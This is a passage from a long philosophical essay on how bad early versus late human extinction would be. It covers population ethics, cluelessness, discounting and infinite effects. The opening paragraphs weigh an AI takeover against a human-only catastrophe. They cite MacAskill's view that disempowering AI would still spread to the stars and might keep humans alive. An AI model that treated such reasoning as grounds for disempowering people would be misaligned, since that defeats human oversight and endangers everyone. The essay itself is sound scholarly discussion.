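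If replacement is likely, an AI takeover could be much worse than a disaster that killed only humans. Suppose again that human civilisation is worth 1, and that other species and aliens would do equally well. A virus that killed only humans would leave a future worth 0.75 on average. AI systems that took over would probably keep aliens out, as MacAskill notes, and they could easily prevent a new species from rising on Earth. If their civilisation were worth only 0.1, the takeover would destroy 90% of the future's value, while the virus would destroy 25%. *Updating the importance of reducing the chance of a misaligned AI* concludes that stopping a misaligned AI from spreading through space becomes more important if other civilisations would replace us anyway. But if the AI civilisation were worth more than 0.75, the virus would be worse.

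In May 2026, MacAskill applied this reasoning to the present century in a comment on Hutchinson's post. He wrote that in essentially every case where AI disempowers humanity, AI still goes to the stars, and that if an engineered disease killed everyone, a technologically capable species would probably evolve in the time Earth has left. He therefore gave a probability of less than 1% to an event by 2100 that prevents Earth-originating life from ever spreading to the stars, but more than 50% to one that meaningfully affects the long-term value of Earth-originating civilisation. He accepted that cluelessness lowers the second figure if we count only predictable effects, but not by enough to change his view.

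It is hard to compare the two probabilities without knowing how large the effects are. An event that leaves the future permanently empty destroys all its value, whereas one that "meaningfully" affects the future might change its value by only a few percent. A 1% chance of losing all that value is as bad in expectation as a 50% chance of losing 2% of it.

Most objections in the discussion were about what would happen to people after a takeover. MacAskill had said that the human species survives in most such cases, and Tristan Katz replied that there are compelling arguments that extinction is the most likely result. MacAskill then estimated that, if humans were disempowered, the chance of their surviving past 2100 would be more than 50%, and perhaps 80% or more. He argued that AI systems could take power without killing everyone, and that supporting all of today's civilisation would use only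 about one part in ten trillion of the solar system's resources. Humans could therefore survive even if only a few AI systems had a slight motive to keep them alive, such as nostalgia, a past promise, or a wish to study them. Linch, another commenter, mostly agreed, but expected a takeover to kill either less than 5% of people or more than 95%.

This dispute matters a great deal to everyone alive, but it hardly affects the 1% figure, because MacAskill expects AI to reach the stars whether or not it kills us. A commenter called Jari raised the more damaging objection that somebody might create mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's normal molecules) before anyone develops AGI. New technologies over the next 75 years could also make it much easier to destroy the world.

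If a disaster killed only humans, and a successor had a 50% chance of evolving and reaching the stars, the probability of such a disaster by 2100 could be nearly 2% without taking MacAskill's total above 1%. With a 10% chance of a successor, which is closer to Ord's view, the limit would be about 1.1%. But mirror bacteria might also kill many of the plants and animals from which a successor would have to evolve. If they made a successor impossible, a 1% chance of that disaster would mean MacAskill's estimate is too low.

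## Whether the extra years would be good

The argument works only if the 100,000 extra years have positive expected value, because ten trillion bad lives would count against late extinction.

To judge whether the extra years would be good, we need a view about the average life but not about the details. Suppose that 95% of the extra people have lives worth +1, and 5% have lives so painful that they are worth −10. The average is 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 10 = 0.45, so the ten trillion lives are worth 4.5 trillion, no matter which people have the painful lives. The total would be negative if more than about 9% of people had such lives. Fanciullo points out that if humanity had ended in 1900, the world would have lost all the good in the lives of everyone born since. Someone in 1900 could not have foreseen the world wars or penicillin, but could still have had a view about whether the coming century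 would be worth living through.

The average has to be taken over lives, not over possible futures. Suppose there is a 90% chance that one trillion people will live at +5 each, and a 10% chance that 91 trillion will live at −1 each. The expected number of people is ten trillion, and the average over futures looks good: 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 1 = 4.4. But the expected total is 0.9 × 5 trillion − 0.1 × 91 trillion, or −4.6 trillion. Futures with more people have more effect on the total, so an optimist needs some reason to think that those futures in particular would be good.

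### What the main theories imply

Population ethics compares outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. *Population Ethics*, part of an online textbook on utilitarianism, surveys five main approaches. Some philosophers also give suffering extra weight. Ignoring animals for now, suppose each of the ten trillion people has 10 units of happiness and 4 of suffering, for a net welfare of 6.

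| View | What counts | Value of the ten trillion lives |
|---|---|---|
| Total | Everyone's net welfare | +60 trillion |
| Critical-level, with a level of 5 | Each person's net welfare minus 5 | +10 trillion |
| Critical-level, with a level of 7 | Each person's net welfare minus 7 | −10 trillion |
| Average | The average welfare of everyone who ever lives | The average rises from 3 to about 6 |
| Strict person-affecting | The welfare of people who exist whatever we choose | None |
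| Suffering counts triple | Happiness minus three times suffering | −20 trillion |
| Negative utilitarian | Suffering only | −40 trillion |

(The row for the average view assumes that the 100 billion or so people who have lived so far had an average welfare of 3.)

Most arguments about huge future populations rely on the total view, on which late extinction is better as long as average net welfare is above zero. But animals' welfare counts too. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, notes that American farms produced nearly 9 billion broiler chickens in 2007, or about 30 for each American, which comes to 2,400 over an 80-year life. If everybody in the next 100,000 years ate chicken at that rate and a human life was worth 6, total welfare would be negative whenever the average chicken's life was worth less than −0.0025. Many people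 think broilers have wretched lives, but Norwood and Lusk, whom Mogensen cites, think the birds' lives are short and dull but don't involve large-scale suffering.

Some philosophers would avoid this result by measuring welfare in two dimensions, one for higher goods such as friendship and understanding, and one for ordinary pleasure and pain. The second dimension matters only when lives or outcomes are equal in the first. No number of slightly bad chicken lives could then outweigh the good human ones. But unless extreme suffering also counts in the higher dimension, no amount of torture could outweigh them either, which is very hard to believe.

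Humans also displace wild animals. If most wild animals have lives slightly worth living, human survival prevents a great many of those lives. If most have bad lives, because they starve or get eaten soon after birth, displacing them is a benefit. Mogensen considers the evidence far from conclusive.

Critical-level views are meant to avoid what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. On the total view, for any population of very happy people, there is a better one made up of a vast number of people whose lives are barely worth living. Critical-level views avoid this by holding that adding a life improves the world only if its welfare is above a certain positive level. But if that level is 7, adding ten trillion people with a welfare of 6, all glad to be alive, makes the world worse by as much as adding a billion people in agony at −9,993 each. So if we accept a critical level, we need to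 know how high it is, and it is hard to see how we could find out.

### The average view in a large world

On the average view, the number of future people hardly seems to matter. In the table, ten trillion lives raise the average from 3 to 5.97, and a thousand times as many would raise it only to 6.00. So the average view seems a natural choice for someone who doubts that the size of the future makes extinction especially important.

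But Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, prove that the average view behaves differently when there is a large "background population" of individuals who exist whatever we do. Suppose that this background has *Z* members with average welfare *z*, and we add *F* people with average welfare *f*. The average changes by

(*Zz* + *Ff*) / (*Z* + *F*) − *z* = *F*(*f* − *z*) / (*Z* + *F*).

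If *Z* is much larger than *F*, the denominator is practically *Z*, so doubling the number of added people doubles the improvement. The average view then ranks outcomes almost exactly as a critical-level view with level *z* would.

The background population is large if animals count. In an earlier version of the paper, Tarsney and Thomas (2020) estimate that at least 6.6 × 10^17 mammals have lived since the dinosaurs died out. They assume that 100 billion were alive at any time and that 10 billion were born each year. Weighting each mammal by its lifespan and the number of neurons in its cortex reduces the estimate to about 10^13.

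In the example, suppose today's 8 billion people have a welfare of 5, the ten trillion extra people would have 6, and the background averages 0. We can compare adding the ten trillion people with raising everybody alive today from 5 to 6.

| Background population | Value of adding ten trillion lives, relative to raising everyone alive today by one unit |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| 10^13 | 3,750 |
| 6.6 × 10^17 | 7,500 |
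| Total view, for comparison | 7,500 |

Tarsney and Thomas get similar results when they consider risks instead of certain outcomes. With 10^17 future people and a background population of 10^20, the average view implies that cutting the probability of catastrophe by one in a billion is worth about 2% of the welfare of everyone alive. Without a background population, it would be worth about two billionths of that welfare. Variable-value views, which resemble the total view for small populations and the average view for large ones, also approach critical-level views when the background population is large.

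The theorem implies that population size matters on the average view, but not that a larger population is better. If the background population is mostly wild animals with lives slightly worse than nothing, almost any decent human life would raise the average. If it is mostly blissful aliens, adding ten trillion people with a welfare of 6 would lower it. Someone who accepts the average view therefore has to form a view about the number and welfare of animals and aliens before deciding whether human extinction would be bad.

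That seems absurd, and one remedy is to count only individuals whom our actions could still affect. Tarsney and Thomas show that this can lead people to make the world worse on purpose. Suppose Anna can create either a person now with welfare 0 or a person later with welfare −1. Ben will then choose between creating three people at 5 and one person at 6. If Anna creates the person at 0, that person will be dead when Ben chooses, so he ignores them and creates the one person at 6. Anna counts both people, so her average is 3. If she creates the person at −1, that person will still be alive, and Ben gets a higher average by creating the three people. Anna's average is then 3.5, so she creates the person with the bad life, even though the person at 0 and the three at 5 would have averaged 3.75.

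### People who might never exist

Thornley defines person-affecting views as views on which the moral importance of a person's welfare depends on when they exist, or on whether they exist in every possible outcome. Strict versions ignore anyone whose existence depends on our choice. Early extinction can still be very bad on these views if it kills people. If it kills 8 billion people who would each have lived another 40 years, they lose 3.2 × 10^11 person-years. That is an immense loss, but only 1/2,500 of the person-years in the example. If people died out by choosing not to have children, nobody would lose any years of life.

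Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, distinguishes "equivalence views", on which extinction is only as bad as the way it happens, from "further-loss views", on which the absence of later people, or of what they would have done, also matters. A strict person-affecting view usually leads to an equivalence view, on which the size of the future doesn't affect how bad extinction is.

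Many people instead hold the asymmetric view that creating a miserable person makes the world worse, but creating a happy person makes it neither better nor worse. If 1% of the ten trillion people were miserable, there would be 100 billion bad lives, and the happy lives would not offset them. On this view, extinction seems to be the better outcome.

Mogensen shows that it doesn't follow, because it assumes that something bad plus something neutral must be bad overall. Consider three worlds:

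- Anna exists alone, with welfare 5.
- Anna has 5, and Ben exists with 1.
- Anna and Ben both have 4.

The world where Anna and Ben both have 4 is better than the one where Anna has 5 and Ben has 1, since it has more welfare and shares it equally. On the asymmetric view, adding Ben at 1 doesn't make the world worse than if Anna were alone at 5. So the world where both have 4 can't be worse than Anna alone either, which means that Ben's existence, though supposed to be neutral, has cancelled Anna's loss.

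It can also cancel a gain. If Anna goes from 5 to 6 while Ben comes into existence at 1, similar reasoning shows that the result can't be better than Anna alone at 5. An asymmetric view may therefore imply that late extinction is neither better nor worse than early extinction, nor exactly as good. V(survival) − V(E) would then have no definite value, so the formula for comparing acts couldn't use it.

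Thornley has another objection to person-affecting views. People often adopt them to avoid the repugnant conclusion and similar problems, but he argues that equally troubling problems arise in imaginary cases where one person splits into two. If he is right, avoiding such problems is a weaker reason to ignore possible people than it first appears.

### Giving suffering more weight

On views that give suffering extra weight, whether the extra years would be good depends on the ratio of happiness to suffering. If each life contains 10 units of happiness and 4 of suffering, later extinction is better if a unit of suffering counts for less than 2.5 times as much as a unit of happiness, and worse if it counts for more. Prioritarianism, on which a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, also gives a bad life more weight than a life that is good to the same degree.

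Negative utilitarianism gives no weight to happiness, so ten trillion lives with any suffering in them count against late extinction. Mogensen points out that even this view doesn't automatically favour human extinction, because animals would go on suffering without humans. If humans would eventually reduce that suffering by more than they added, a negative utilitarian should want them to survive.

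A less extreme view is that no amount of happiness can outweigh some kinds of very severe suffering. Ten trillion people would almost certainly include some who suffered that badly. But according to the Center for Reducing Suffering's *comments on the weight of suffering*, one can give such suffering priority without concluding that extinction would be better all things considered, because one can also hold other principles. That is true, but those principles would have to be very strong to favour late extinction.

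Equality is a further complication, because if every unequal pair of people makes the world worse, adding people will nearly always increase inequality. Gustaf Arrhenius, whom Mogensen discusses, suggests also counting every equal pair as making the world better. A world with one person at welfare level 10 and 999 people at level 20 has 999 unequal pairs but 498,501 equal ones, so it could be better for equality than a world with only one person at each level.

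### Reasons other than lost welfare

Some philosophers think extinction would be bad even if creating happy people has no value. Jonathan Bennett wrote in 1978 that it would be a shame if humanity's story stopped soon, because some of its long-term endeavours are incomplete. He regarded this as a personal preference. In *Unfinished Business* (2023), Knutzen develops it into a reason others could share.

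Humans have farmed for only about 12,000 years, and most of their scientific discoveries are far more recent. Knutzen thinks that extinction would be bad partly because it would prevent valuable cultural development, such as further progress in science. Not every unfinished task is a reason to keep people existing. Finding out whether there is intelligent life elsewhere might be one, but making sure that nobody goes hungry is not, although it is urgent if people exist.

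This account gives a reason to prefer late extinction to early extinction without assuming that each added person makes the world better, but it doesn't make ten trillion lives ten times as important as one trillion. If scientists discovered everything they could in the first 5,000 years, the remaining 95,000 years would add nothing to that project. The account explains why extinction in year 30 would be too soon, but not why extinction in year 100,030 would be much better than extinction in year 5,030.

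Samuel Scheffler's explanation depends on our attachment to human life as we know it. We want the things we value to continue, and extinction would end them. Knutzen notes that this explanation gives no special weight to progress, so a culture that never changed might satisfy it just as well. The explanation may also give us less reason to care about the later part of the 100,000 years, when people might value things that we wouldn't recognise.

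Johann Frick thinks that humanity is valuable in itself because of its unique capacities, and that we should respond to this value by preserving humanity. Mogensen is sceptical. Frick offers the argument partly for people who think that adding happy lives is neutral, but neutrality can cancel the value of preserving humanity just as it cancelled Anna's gain. Humans have also committed atrocities and driven many other species to extinction, so it isn't obvious that humanity deserves to be preserved for its own sake.

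Perfectionists value excellence in art, science and other pursuits. Parfit thought they should want humanity to survive because its greatest achievements probably lie ahead. But Thomas Hurka finds it plausible to average excellence instead of adding it up. Mogensen gives the example of Francis Ford Coppola, whose career might have been better overall if he had retired after *Apocalypse Now*. If humanity's achievements declined for 90,000 years after a brilliant first 10,000, a perfectionist who averages excellence might prefer that humanity had ended earlier.

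Quality of life matters on all of these accounts. As Mogensen says, any minimally plausible moral view must allow that extinction would be better than a future with a high enough proportion of horrible lives. But these accounts may still justify survival when the welfare of the added people is close to zero.

### How confident we need to be

It is hard to say how likely the future is to be good. In surveys Mogensen cites, about 84% of people say they are very or quite happy. But people may exaggerate their happiness, and the surveys cannot include animals or people in the far future.

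A preprint, *Axiological Cluelessness* (2025), examines what follows if we know nothing about the net value of the distant future. It cites Philip Tetlock's finding that experts' political and economic forecasts approached chance within five years. If we have no information about what will happen thousands of years from now, every possible utopia is as plausible as a corresponding dystopia, and the expected value of the long-term future is zero. Preventing extinction would then be worth only as much as saving the people who would die in it.

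The preprint revises an earlier estimate of the value of spending $250 billion on health systems to cut the risk of biological catastrophe by 1% of its current level. The original estimate assumed that extinction would prevent 10^16 years of life. In five of its six versions, the programme cost less than $100 per year of life saved, which is roughly what the best global health charities achieve. If we count only 50 years for each of the 8 billion people alive today, extinction would prevent 4 × 10^11 years of life, and the programme does better than the charities in only one version.

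If the probability that the future is good overall rises from 50% to just 50.1%, the programme is again the better choice on four of the six versions. The preprint's model spreads possible futures evenly across the range from every life being bad to every life being good. If *p* is the probability that good lives outnumber bad ones, the expected surplus of good years is (*p* − 0.5) times the total. At 50.1%, that is a thousandth of 10^16, or 10^13 person-years. The 100,000-year example contains only 8 × 10^14 person-years, so the same surplus would require a probability of about 51.3%.

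The preprint calls the future's value "astronomical" only if it is at least that of 10^14 good lives. The example contains a tenth as many lives, so it wouldn't qualify even if every life were good. But ten trillion good lives would still be 1,250 times the number of people alive today.

The 50.1% figure depends on bad futures being no more extreme than good ones. If a typical bad future is *k* times as bad as a typical good one is good, the expected value is positive only if the probability of a good future is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*). That is 75% if *k* is 3, and 91% if *k* is 10. Somebody who thinks the worst suffering is far more intense than the greatest happiness therefore needs to put the probability of a good future well above 50.1% to expect the extra years to be good overall.

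Nearly everyone tries to avoid misery, so when people have power over their own lives, there is some reason to think utopias are more likely than dystopias. This reason is much weaker for farmed animals and for people under somebody else's control. The sign premise is therefore plausible if most people in the future can improve their own lives, but doubtful if most sentient beings can't.

### How far ahead to count

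Some people would give less weight to welfare merely because it comes later. This discounting makes the extra 100,000 years count for less, but it can't make them bad if every year is good. At a discount rate of 0.1% per year, they are worth about as much as 970 years today. At 1%, they are worth 74 years, or about 7 billion lives instead of ten trillion. Late extinction is still better than early extinction, but by a much smaller margin. A 1% rate also implies that one death today matters as much as about 21,000 deaths 1,000 years from now, which is why many philosophers reject it.

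Discounting can change the sign of the total if good and bad years come at different times. If the first 1,000 extra years are worth +1 each and the other 99,000 are worth −1 each, the undiscounted total is −98,000, but the discounted total is positive at any rate above about 0.07% per year.

How far ahead we count also determines the result of Schwitzgebel's Dolphin Argument, in which Earth is worth X per year with humans, X/100 without them and X/200 after a catastrophe. In the table, humans last another 100,000 years instead of his 10,000.

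| Period counted | Humans die out peacefully now | Humans last 100,000 years, then damage the planet |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 years | 1,000X | 100,000X |
| 19.9 million years | 199,000X | 199,000X |
| 1 billion years | 10 million X | about 5.1 million X |

Over the first 100,000 years, survival is 100 times better. Over a billion years, peaceful extinction is almost twice as good, because a small annual loss continues for 10,000 times as long as humanity does. If humans last ten times as long as Schwitzgebel assumed, survival's score over the billion years rises only from about 5.0 to 5.1 million X. Humans would have to last about 5 million years for survival to overtake peaceful extinction. But a discount rate of one part in 20 million per year would put survival ahead again.

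We can't stop counting after 100,000 years just because that gives the answer we want. If the planet would be worse for a billion years, those years matter to the animals living in them. But the damage would probably end much sooner, as it did after earlier mass extinctions. And if early and late human extinction damaged the planet equally, early extinction would score 5.0 million X over a billion years and late extinction 5.1 million X, and late extinction would be better over any period.

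Schwitzgebel argues that anybody can make up a plausible story about the next billion years, attach numbers to it and get a surprising recommendation. He gives a second example in which starting a nuclear war is a good idea. Suppose the war has a 5% chance of killing everyone, but otherwise frightens the survivors into reducing the risk of extinction from 2% to 1.9% per century for 10,000 years. Humanity's chance of surviving those 10,000 years would rise from 13.3% to 14.0%.

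Even on these numbers, the war is a mistake if we count all the years that people live and the risk returns to 2% after 10,000 years. Humanity then lasts about 4,900 years on average without the war and 4,870 with it, because the 5% chance of immediate extinction removes more time than the survivors' caution adds. If humanity instead became permanently safe after 10,000 years, the slightly higher chance of surviving that long would matter most, and the war would be better by this measure.

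## When a large difference outweighs what is unknown

Even if the next 100,000 years would probably be good, preventing extinction might have other effects that nobody can estimate, and these could matter more. Cowen (2006) answers a general version of this worry in *The Epistemic Problem Does Not Refute Consequentialism*, arguing that some near-term benefits are so large that we should pursue them even though our long-run estimates vary enormously.

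Cowen's main example is a suicide bomber who plans to set off a nuclear device in midtown Manhattan. Stopping the bomber saves millions of lives. It also changes who is conceived from then on, and one of those people could be another Hitler. The explosion might have frightened governments into disarming. Cowen thinks we should obviously still stop the bomber. Nobody would be relieved to hear that the bomb had gone off, and the long run also looks worse after an explosion, since it could encourage more attacks or start a wider collapse.

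Cowen asks anyone who is unconvinced to imagine a larger attack, on the whole United States or the whole world. His last case is a cosmic disaster that destroys 99.9999% of all intelligent life in the universe. Something more wonderful might grow from what remained, but he thinks that objection is silly at this scale.

Cowen also argues that history might end soon whatever we do, perhaps because of an asteroid. If the long run is incalculable, he says, the possibility of a short future should decide what we do, and in a short future it is clearly better to save Manhattan. This argument works only if we can leave the incalculable effects out of the calculation. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a short future, and that stopping the bomber saves a million lives either way. If the future is long, the unknown effects are worth somewhere between −100 million and +100 million lives. The expected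 total then lies between −98 million and +100 million, so the chance of a short future doesn't determine whether stopping the bomber is better. In his 2018 interview on Conversations with Tyler, Cowen himself said that a 63% chance of long-term progress would dominate a 37% chance of decline.

### A dog, a hundred civilians and fifty symphonies

Lenman imagines Allied commanders choosing between two French beaches for the D-Day landings. One beach is probably much better for defeating Hitler, but nobody knows which. The only known difference is that landing at beach A will break a dog's leg. Lenman finds it hard to believe that the dog's injury should decide the choice.

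Cowen suspects that this reaction relies on what he calls the Principle of Roughness. Sometimes we can judge two very different options only roughly equal, and a small improvement to one doesn't make it better than the other. If we think Beethoven and Mozart are roughly equal, finding a lovely two-minute piano piece by Beethoven doesn't oblige us to rank him higher, but finding fifty more symphonies as good as his Fifth probably would.

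Cowen points out, without defending the principle, that it counts only against small benefits. If landing at beach A would kill a hundred innocent civilians, he thinks the commanders should obviously choose beach B, even though they know no more than before about how to win the war.

A little knowledge about something important can also be enough to decide between two options. Suppose beach A would be better in a windstorm, windstorms are rare, and we otherwise have no idea which beach is better. Then we should choose A. Or suppose a million children have smallpox, and each of two experimental remedies would cure between 300,000 and 600,000 of them. If we have a slight reason to think one remedy is better, we should use it, even if the range were zero to a million. Lenman's objection is strongest when we know nothing about the major consequences, and Cowen considers that situation a special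 case.

He calls the resulting view "big event consequentialism". It gives special weight to large benefits, such as preventing a nuclear attack, and less weight to small ones, such as making American families $20 richer. How much less depends partly on politics. Under a dictatorship, more depends on who happens to be born and gain power, so uncertainty is more likely to outweigh small benefits than it is in a country with stable laws.

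### How large the benefit has to be

Cowen often describes the problem as one of high variance, but variance alone is no reason to ignore small benefits. Suppose an act's unforeseen effects form a random walk of a million steps, like those of helping the old lady. The act has about a 50.04% chance of doing more good than harm if its known benefit is 1, and about a 98% chance if its known benefit is 2,000. A larger benefit makes us more confident that the act will turn out well, but both acts are worth doing because the unforeseen effects cancel in expectation. By this reasoning, the dog's welfare should determine where to land.

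The size of a known benefit starts to matter when the unknown effects don't average zero. Lewis (2023), in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, thinks the unknown effects of giving bednets are extremely unlikely to cancel neatly. If we still make a precise best estimate of those effects, and it is −50, the known benefit outweighs them only if it is greater than 50.

It matters in another way if we can't give a single estimate. Suppose we can say only that the expected value of the unknown effects lies somewhere between −*K* and +*K*. An act with a known benefit *b* then has an expected value somewhere between *b* − *K* and *b* + *K*. The act is better across the whole range only if *b* is greater than *K*. For example, if *K* is 1,000 lives:

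| Known benefit | Possible expected values | Is the act better? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 life | −999 to +1,001 | Unsettled |
| 900 lives | −100 to +1,900 | Unsettled |
| 1 million lives | +999,000 to +1,001,000 | Yes |

This supports Cowen's verdict about the bomber, as long as *K* is less than the number of lives saved. It fits his verdict about the civilians less well. Suppose winning the war is worth ten million lives, and the difference between the two beaches' chances of success could be up to one percentage point in either direction. Then *K* is 100,000 lives, and a hundred civilians are too few to decide between the beaches. If we should obviously spare them anyway, that is probably because we are treating the two beaches as exactly equal in expectation. But then *K* is zero, and we should spare the dog too. We may hesitate about the dog partly because of a different uncertainty, which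 Cowen mentions, about how to weigh a dog's welfare against a human's.

### Ties that a small improvement doesn't break

A range from −*K* to +*K* can come from an imprecise credence, which is a range of probabilities instead of a single one. Schoenfield (2012), in *Chilling out on epistemic rationality*, defends imprecise credences with the case of a confused detective. Either Smith or Jones committed a crime. Of 103 eyewitnesses, 68 say it was Smith, who owned the gun and has a criminal record. But Smith has an alibi, Jones's footprints were at the scene, and a lie detector that is right 71% of the time points to Jones. The detective has no idea who did it.

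Then the detective learns that 69 eyewitnesses named Smith, not 68. This is evidence against Smith, but it doesn't seem enough to make the detective think Smith is the more likely culprit. Schoenfield calls this insensitivity to mild evidential sweetening. Neither a claim nor its opposite seems more likely to you, and evidence that slightly favours one of them doesn't change that.

A single number can't represent this attitude. If the detective is no more confident in either suspect's guilt than in the other's, both probabilities must be 50%, and any extra evidence against one suspect makes that suspect more likely to be guilty. That is how we should treat a coin we thought was fair. If we learn that it is slightly weighted towards heads, we should think heads more likely. Representing the detective's attitude requires a set of probabilities, say from 30% to 70% that Smith did it. The extra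 eyewitness might raise every probability in the set by one point, but the new range, 31% to 71%, still includes 50%.

Schoenfield also presents a puzzle for this view. Suppose a coin toss determined which suspect went into which of two cells, and the detective doesn't know the result. A new eyewitness looks into both cells and says the person in cell 1 did it. The two cells were equally likely to hold the culprit, so the detective should now lean towards cell 1. But the detective knows that tomorrow, on learning who is in cell 1, they will again have no idea whether that person did it. It seems irrational to lean one way when you know that you won't once you know more.

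Schoenfield's solution is that the evidence always supports a precise probability, but that people with limited abilities need not always have one. Schoenfield (2017) later argued in *The Accuracy and Rationality of Imprecise Credences* that philosophers who judge beliefs by their accuracy can't require imprecise credences and will have trouble even permitting them. So it remains disputed whether the range from −*K* to +*K* is a reasonable response to poor evidence or a failure to finish the estimate.

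*Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen 2019) considers how we may act if such ranges are reasonable, using the maximality rule, which permits an act unless some alternative has a higher expected value on every probability assignment in your set. Mogensen applies the rule to donating to either the Against Malaria Foundation, which could save a young child's life for about $4,500, or the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which spends about $7,500 to grant a sick child's wish. Saving a life is better than granting a wish if all else is equal. But with ten trillion future lives at stake, a change of one in ten trillion in the risk of extinction is also worth one life in expectation. If we can't say to within that margin how each donation affects the risk, the rule permits either.

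Mogensen is inclined to think donors should prefer the nets, but he knows of no decision theory that supports this without understating our uncertainty. One problem with the maximality rule is that it can allow you to turn down a guaranteed profit. Suppose your probability for some claim ranges from 20% to 80%, and somebody offers you two bets in a row. One pays $15 if the claim is false and costs $10 if it is true, and the other does the reverse. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5, but each bet alone has an expected value anywhere from −$5 to +$10, so the rule allows you to refuse both.

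*Should you go with your best guess?*, a recent defence of imprecision, accepts that imprecision may leave us with no reason to think that most attempts to help the far future are good, bad or exactly neutral in expectation.

### When the unknown grows with the future

In Cowen's smallpox case, the distant future is equally unpredictable whether or not we cure the children, so it gives us no reason against curing them. Extinction is different because human history is entirely predictable if we go extinct, but not if we survive. Survival might lead to a terrible dictator, but extinction can't lead to a human dictator, so the dangers of survival don't cancel out. We therefore need some estimate of how good the surviving world would be.

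Whether the known benefit of a larger future outweighs the uncertainty depends on the average value of a life and its margin of error, not on the number of lives. Suppose *N* extra people would live, and their lives would be worth *m* each on average, give or take *k*. The known benefit *b* is then *Nm*, and the total margin *K* is *Nk*, so *b* is greater than *K* whenever *m* is greater than *k*, whatever *N* is. If the average life is worth 0.45, give or take 0.2, the total is positive for a thousand people and for ten trillion. If the margin per life is 0.6 instead, the total could be negative for either number.

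We might instead count only the harm to people alive today as known. If they lose 40 years each, the loss is equivalent to 4 billion full lives. Over the next 100,000 years, that loss is enough to make extinction bad overall only if the ten trillion future lives are worth more than −0.0004 of a full life each on average. Over a billion years with the same population, there would be 10^17 lives, and the limit would be −0.00000004. The deaths of everyone alive would be far worse than Cowen's bomb, but 4 billion lives is tiny compared with the number of future lives that makes extinction seem so important.

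The horizon also matters because the two worlds can differ after humans are gone from both, as in the Dolphin Argument. Suppose each extra year of human civilisation is worth 1, so late extinction has a known advantage of 100,000. After year 100,030, Earth might be slightly better or worse than if humanity had died out early.

| How long the later difference lasts | Largest yearly difference that 100,000 can outweigh |
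|---|---|
| 100,000 years | 1 |
| 10 million years | 0.01 |
| 1 billion years | 0.0001 |

Cowen's argument is much stronger if the effects of human activity on Earth eventually fade. If ecosystems recover within ten million years, we only need to know that the two worlds without humans differ by less than 1% of the value of human civilisation. If the difference could last a billion years, we would need to know that it is less than 0.01% of that value, which nobody knows.

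### Suspending judgment about the remote future

Schwitzgebel (2025), in *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*, argues that our influence on events a billion years away is negligible and that we couldn't tell which acts would improve them. He uses stories about dolphins and nuclear war to make us suspend judgment, and compares this method to that of the ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus.

With such enormous stakes, even a 50.1% chance of good results could decide the matter, so he has in mind a more radical uncertainty than good and bad results being *almost* equally likely. He suggests several ways to represent it. We could assume that, for any amount *x*, the act is exactly as likely to make the world better by *x* as to make it worse by *x*. We could assume that an act's expected value over a billion years is the same as over the short and medium term, unless we have good evidence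 otherwise. Or we could conclude that decision theory fails in such cases.

Under either of the first two assumptions, the comparison depends only on nearer effects. This strengthens the case against early extinction, provided that 100,000 years is near enough. Schwitzgebel accepts that a nuclear war would plausibly be bad over the next 1,000 years. He thinks that at some point between 1,000 and a billion years from now, effects become too unpredictable to guide decisions, and he mentions 10,000 years, a million and 10 million as possibilities. That cutoff could therefore come before or after the 100,000 years in the example. But even if we stopped counting after 10,000 years, early extinction would still mean the loss of about a trillion lives.

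The comparison is harder to defend if the value of the remote effects is imprecise than if those effects balance out. A footnote in the December 2023 draft of *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism* suggests that the dolphin and nuclear war cases may involve complex cluelessness. If so, we can't assume that the effects cancel, and someone who counts them needs a known benefit greater than *K*.

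Schwitzgebel would rather not count effects on the remote future at all, even to break a tie, because thinking about them takes effort and can lead to mistakes. He says an expected gain of a quadrillionth of a life may not be worth a millisecond of thought.

However, he concedes that if we could entirely obliterate the Earth, it would be reasonable to think there was a good chance that this would make the billion-year future much worse. (He adds that somebody might doubt even this if they expected future life to be miserable.) Obliterating the Earth would leave no dolphins to evolve and no ecosystems to recover, so it would rule out most of the stories in which the loss turns out for the best, whereas human extinction would not. He therefore accepts judging coarse outcomes a billion years ahead, but objects that the acts available to us don't lead to outcomes that are final enough.

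### Infinite effects

Schwitzgebel's argument about infinity starts from the possibility that the universe will last forever. Long after the last stars have burned out, random fluctuations might very rarely produce new galaxies. If you raise your hand today, you disturb some particles, which disturb others, and eventually a photon might strike a future astronomer's instrument and change her career. Almost everything you do would then have infinitely many good effects and infinitely many bad ones.

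Giving a million dollars to charity has a near-term value of *m*, and using the money to burn down a neighbour's house has a near-term value of *n*. Their total values are *m* + ∞ − ∞ and *n* + ∞ − ∞, which are both undefined, so they can't be compared. Being 99.9% sure that this picture of the universe is false doesn't help, because the expected value of the donation is then 0.999*m* + 0.001 × (∞ − ∞), which is also undefined. A larger known benefit wouldn't help either, because adding any finite number leaves the sum undefined.

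Cowen sets infinity aside as a separate problem because it would remain even if we knew every consequence of our acts. He is right that the problem doesn't come from uncertainty, but anyone who compares acts by their total consequences still has to deal with it.

Tarsney and Wilkinson (2023), in *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, propose comparing two worlds by the differences between them instead of by their totals. Each value in the comparison belongs to one person who might exist, or to one place and time where something valuable might happen. For example, the values might be 0, 1, 1 in one world and 1, 0, 0 in the other, with every later value equal to 1 in both. Both totals are infinite, but subtracting the second world's values from the first's gives −1, +1, +1 and then zero forever, so the first world is better by 1.

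They treat uncertain prospects similarly, ignoring every place where our choice doesn't change the probability of anything valuable happening. Your donation might determine which minds appear after the stars burn out, but you have no reason to think it makes any particular mind more or less likely. Those minds are therefore left out of the comparison, and the donation is better than arson by *m* − *n*. Schwitzgebel doubts that this fully succeeds. Some places might have infinite or undefined prospects, and some choices, such as where to aim a light signal, might change the prospects of an unlimited number of places.

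Human survival is a harder case, because our descendants might learn to create new universes or run infinitely many simulated minds. Preventing extinction would then change infinitely many prospects. Suppose everyone in this infinite population would have a life worth 1, and we raise the probability that they exist from 50% to 51%. This adds 0.01 in expected value for each of them. The total improvement is infinite, so it would take priority over any finite benefit.

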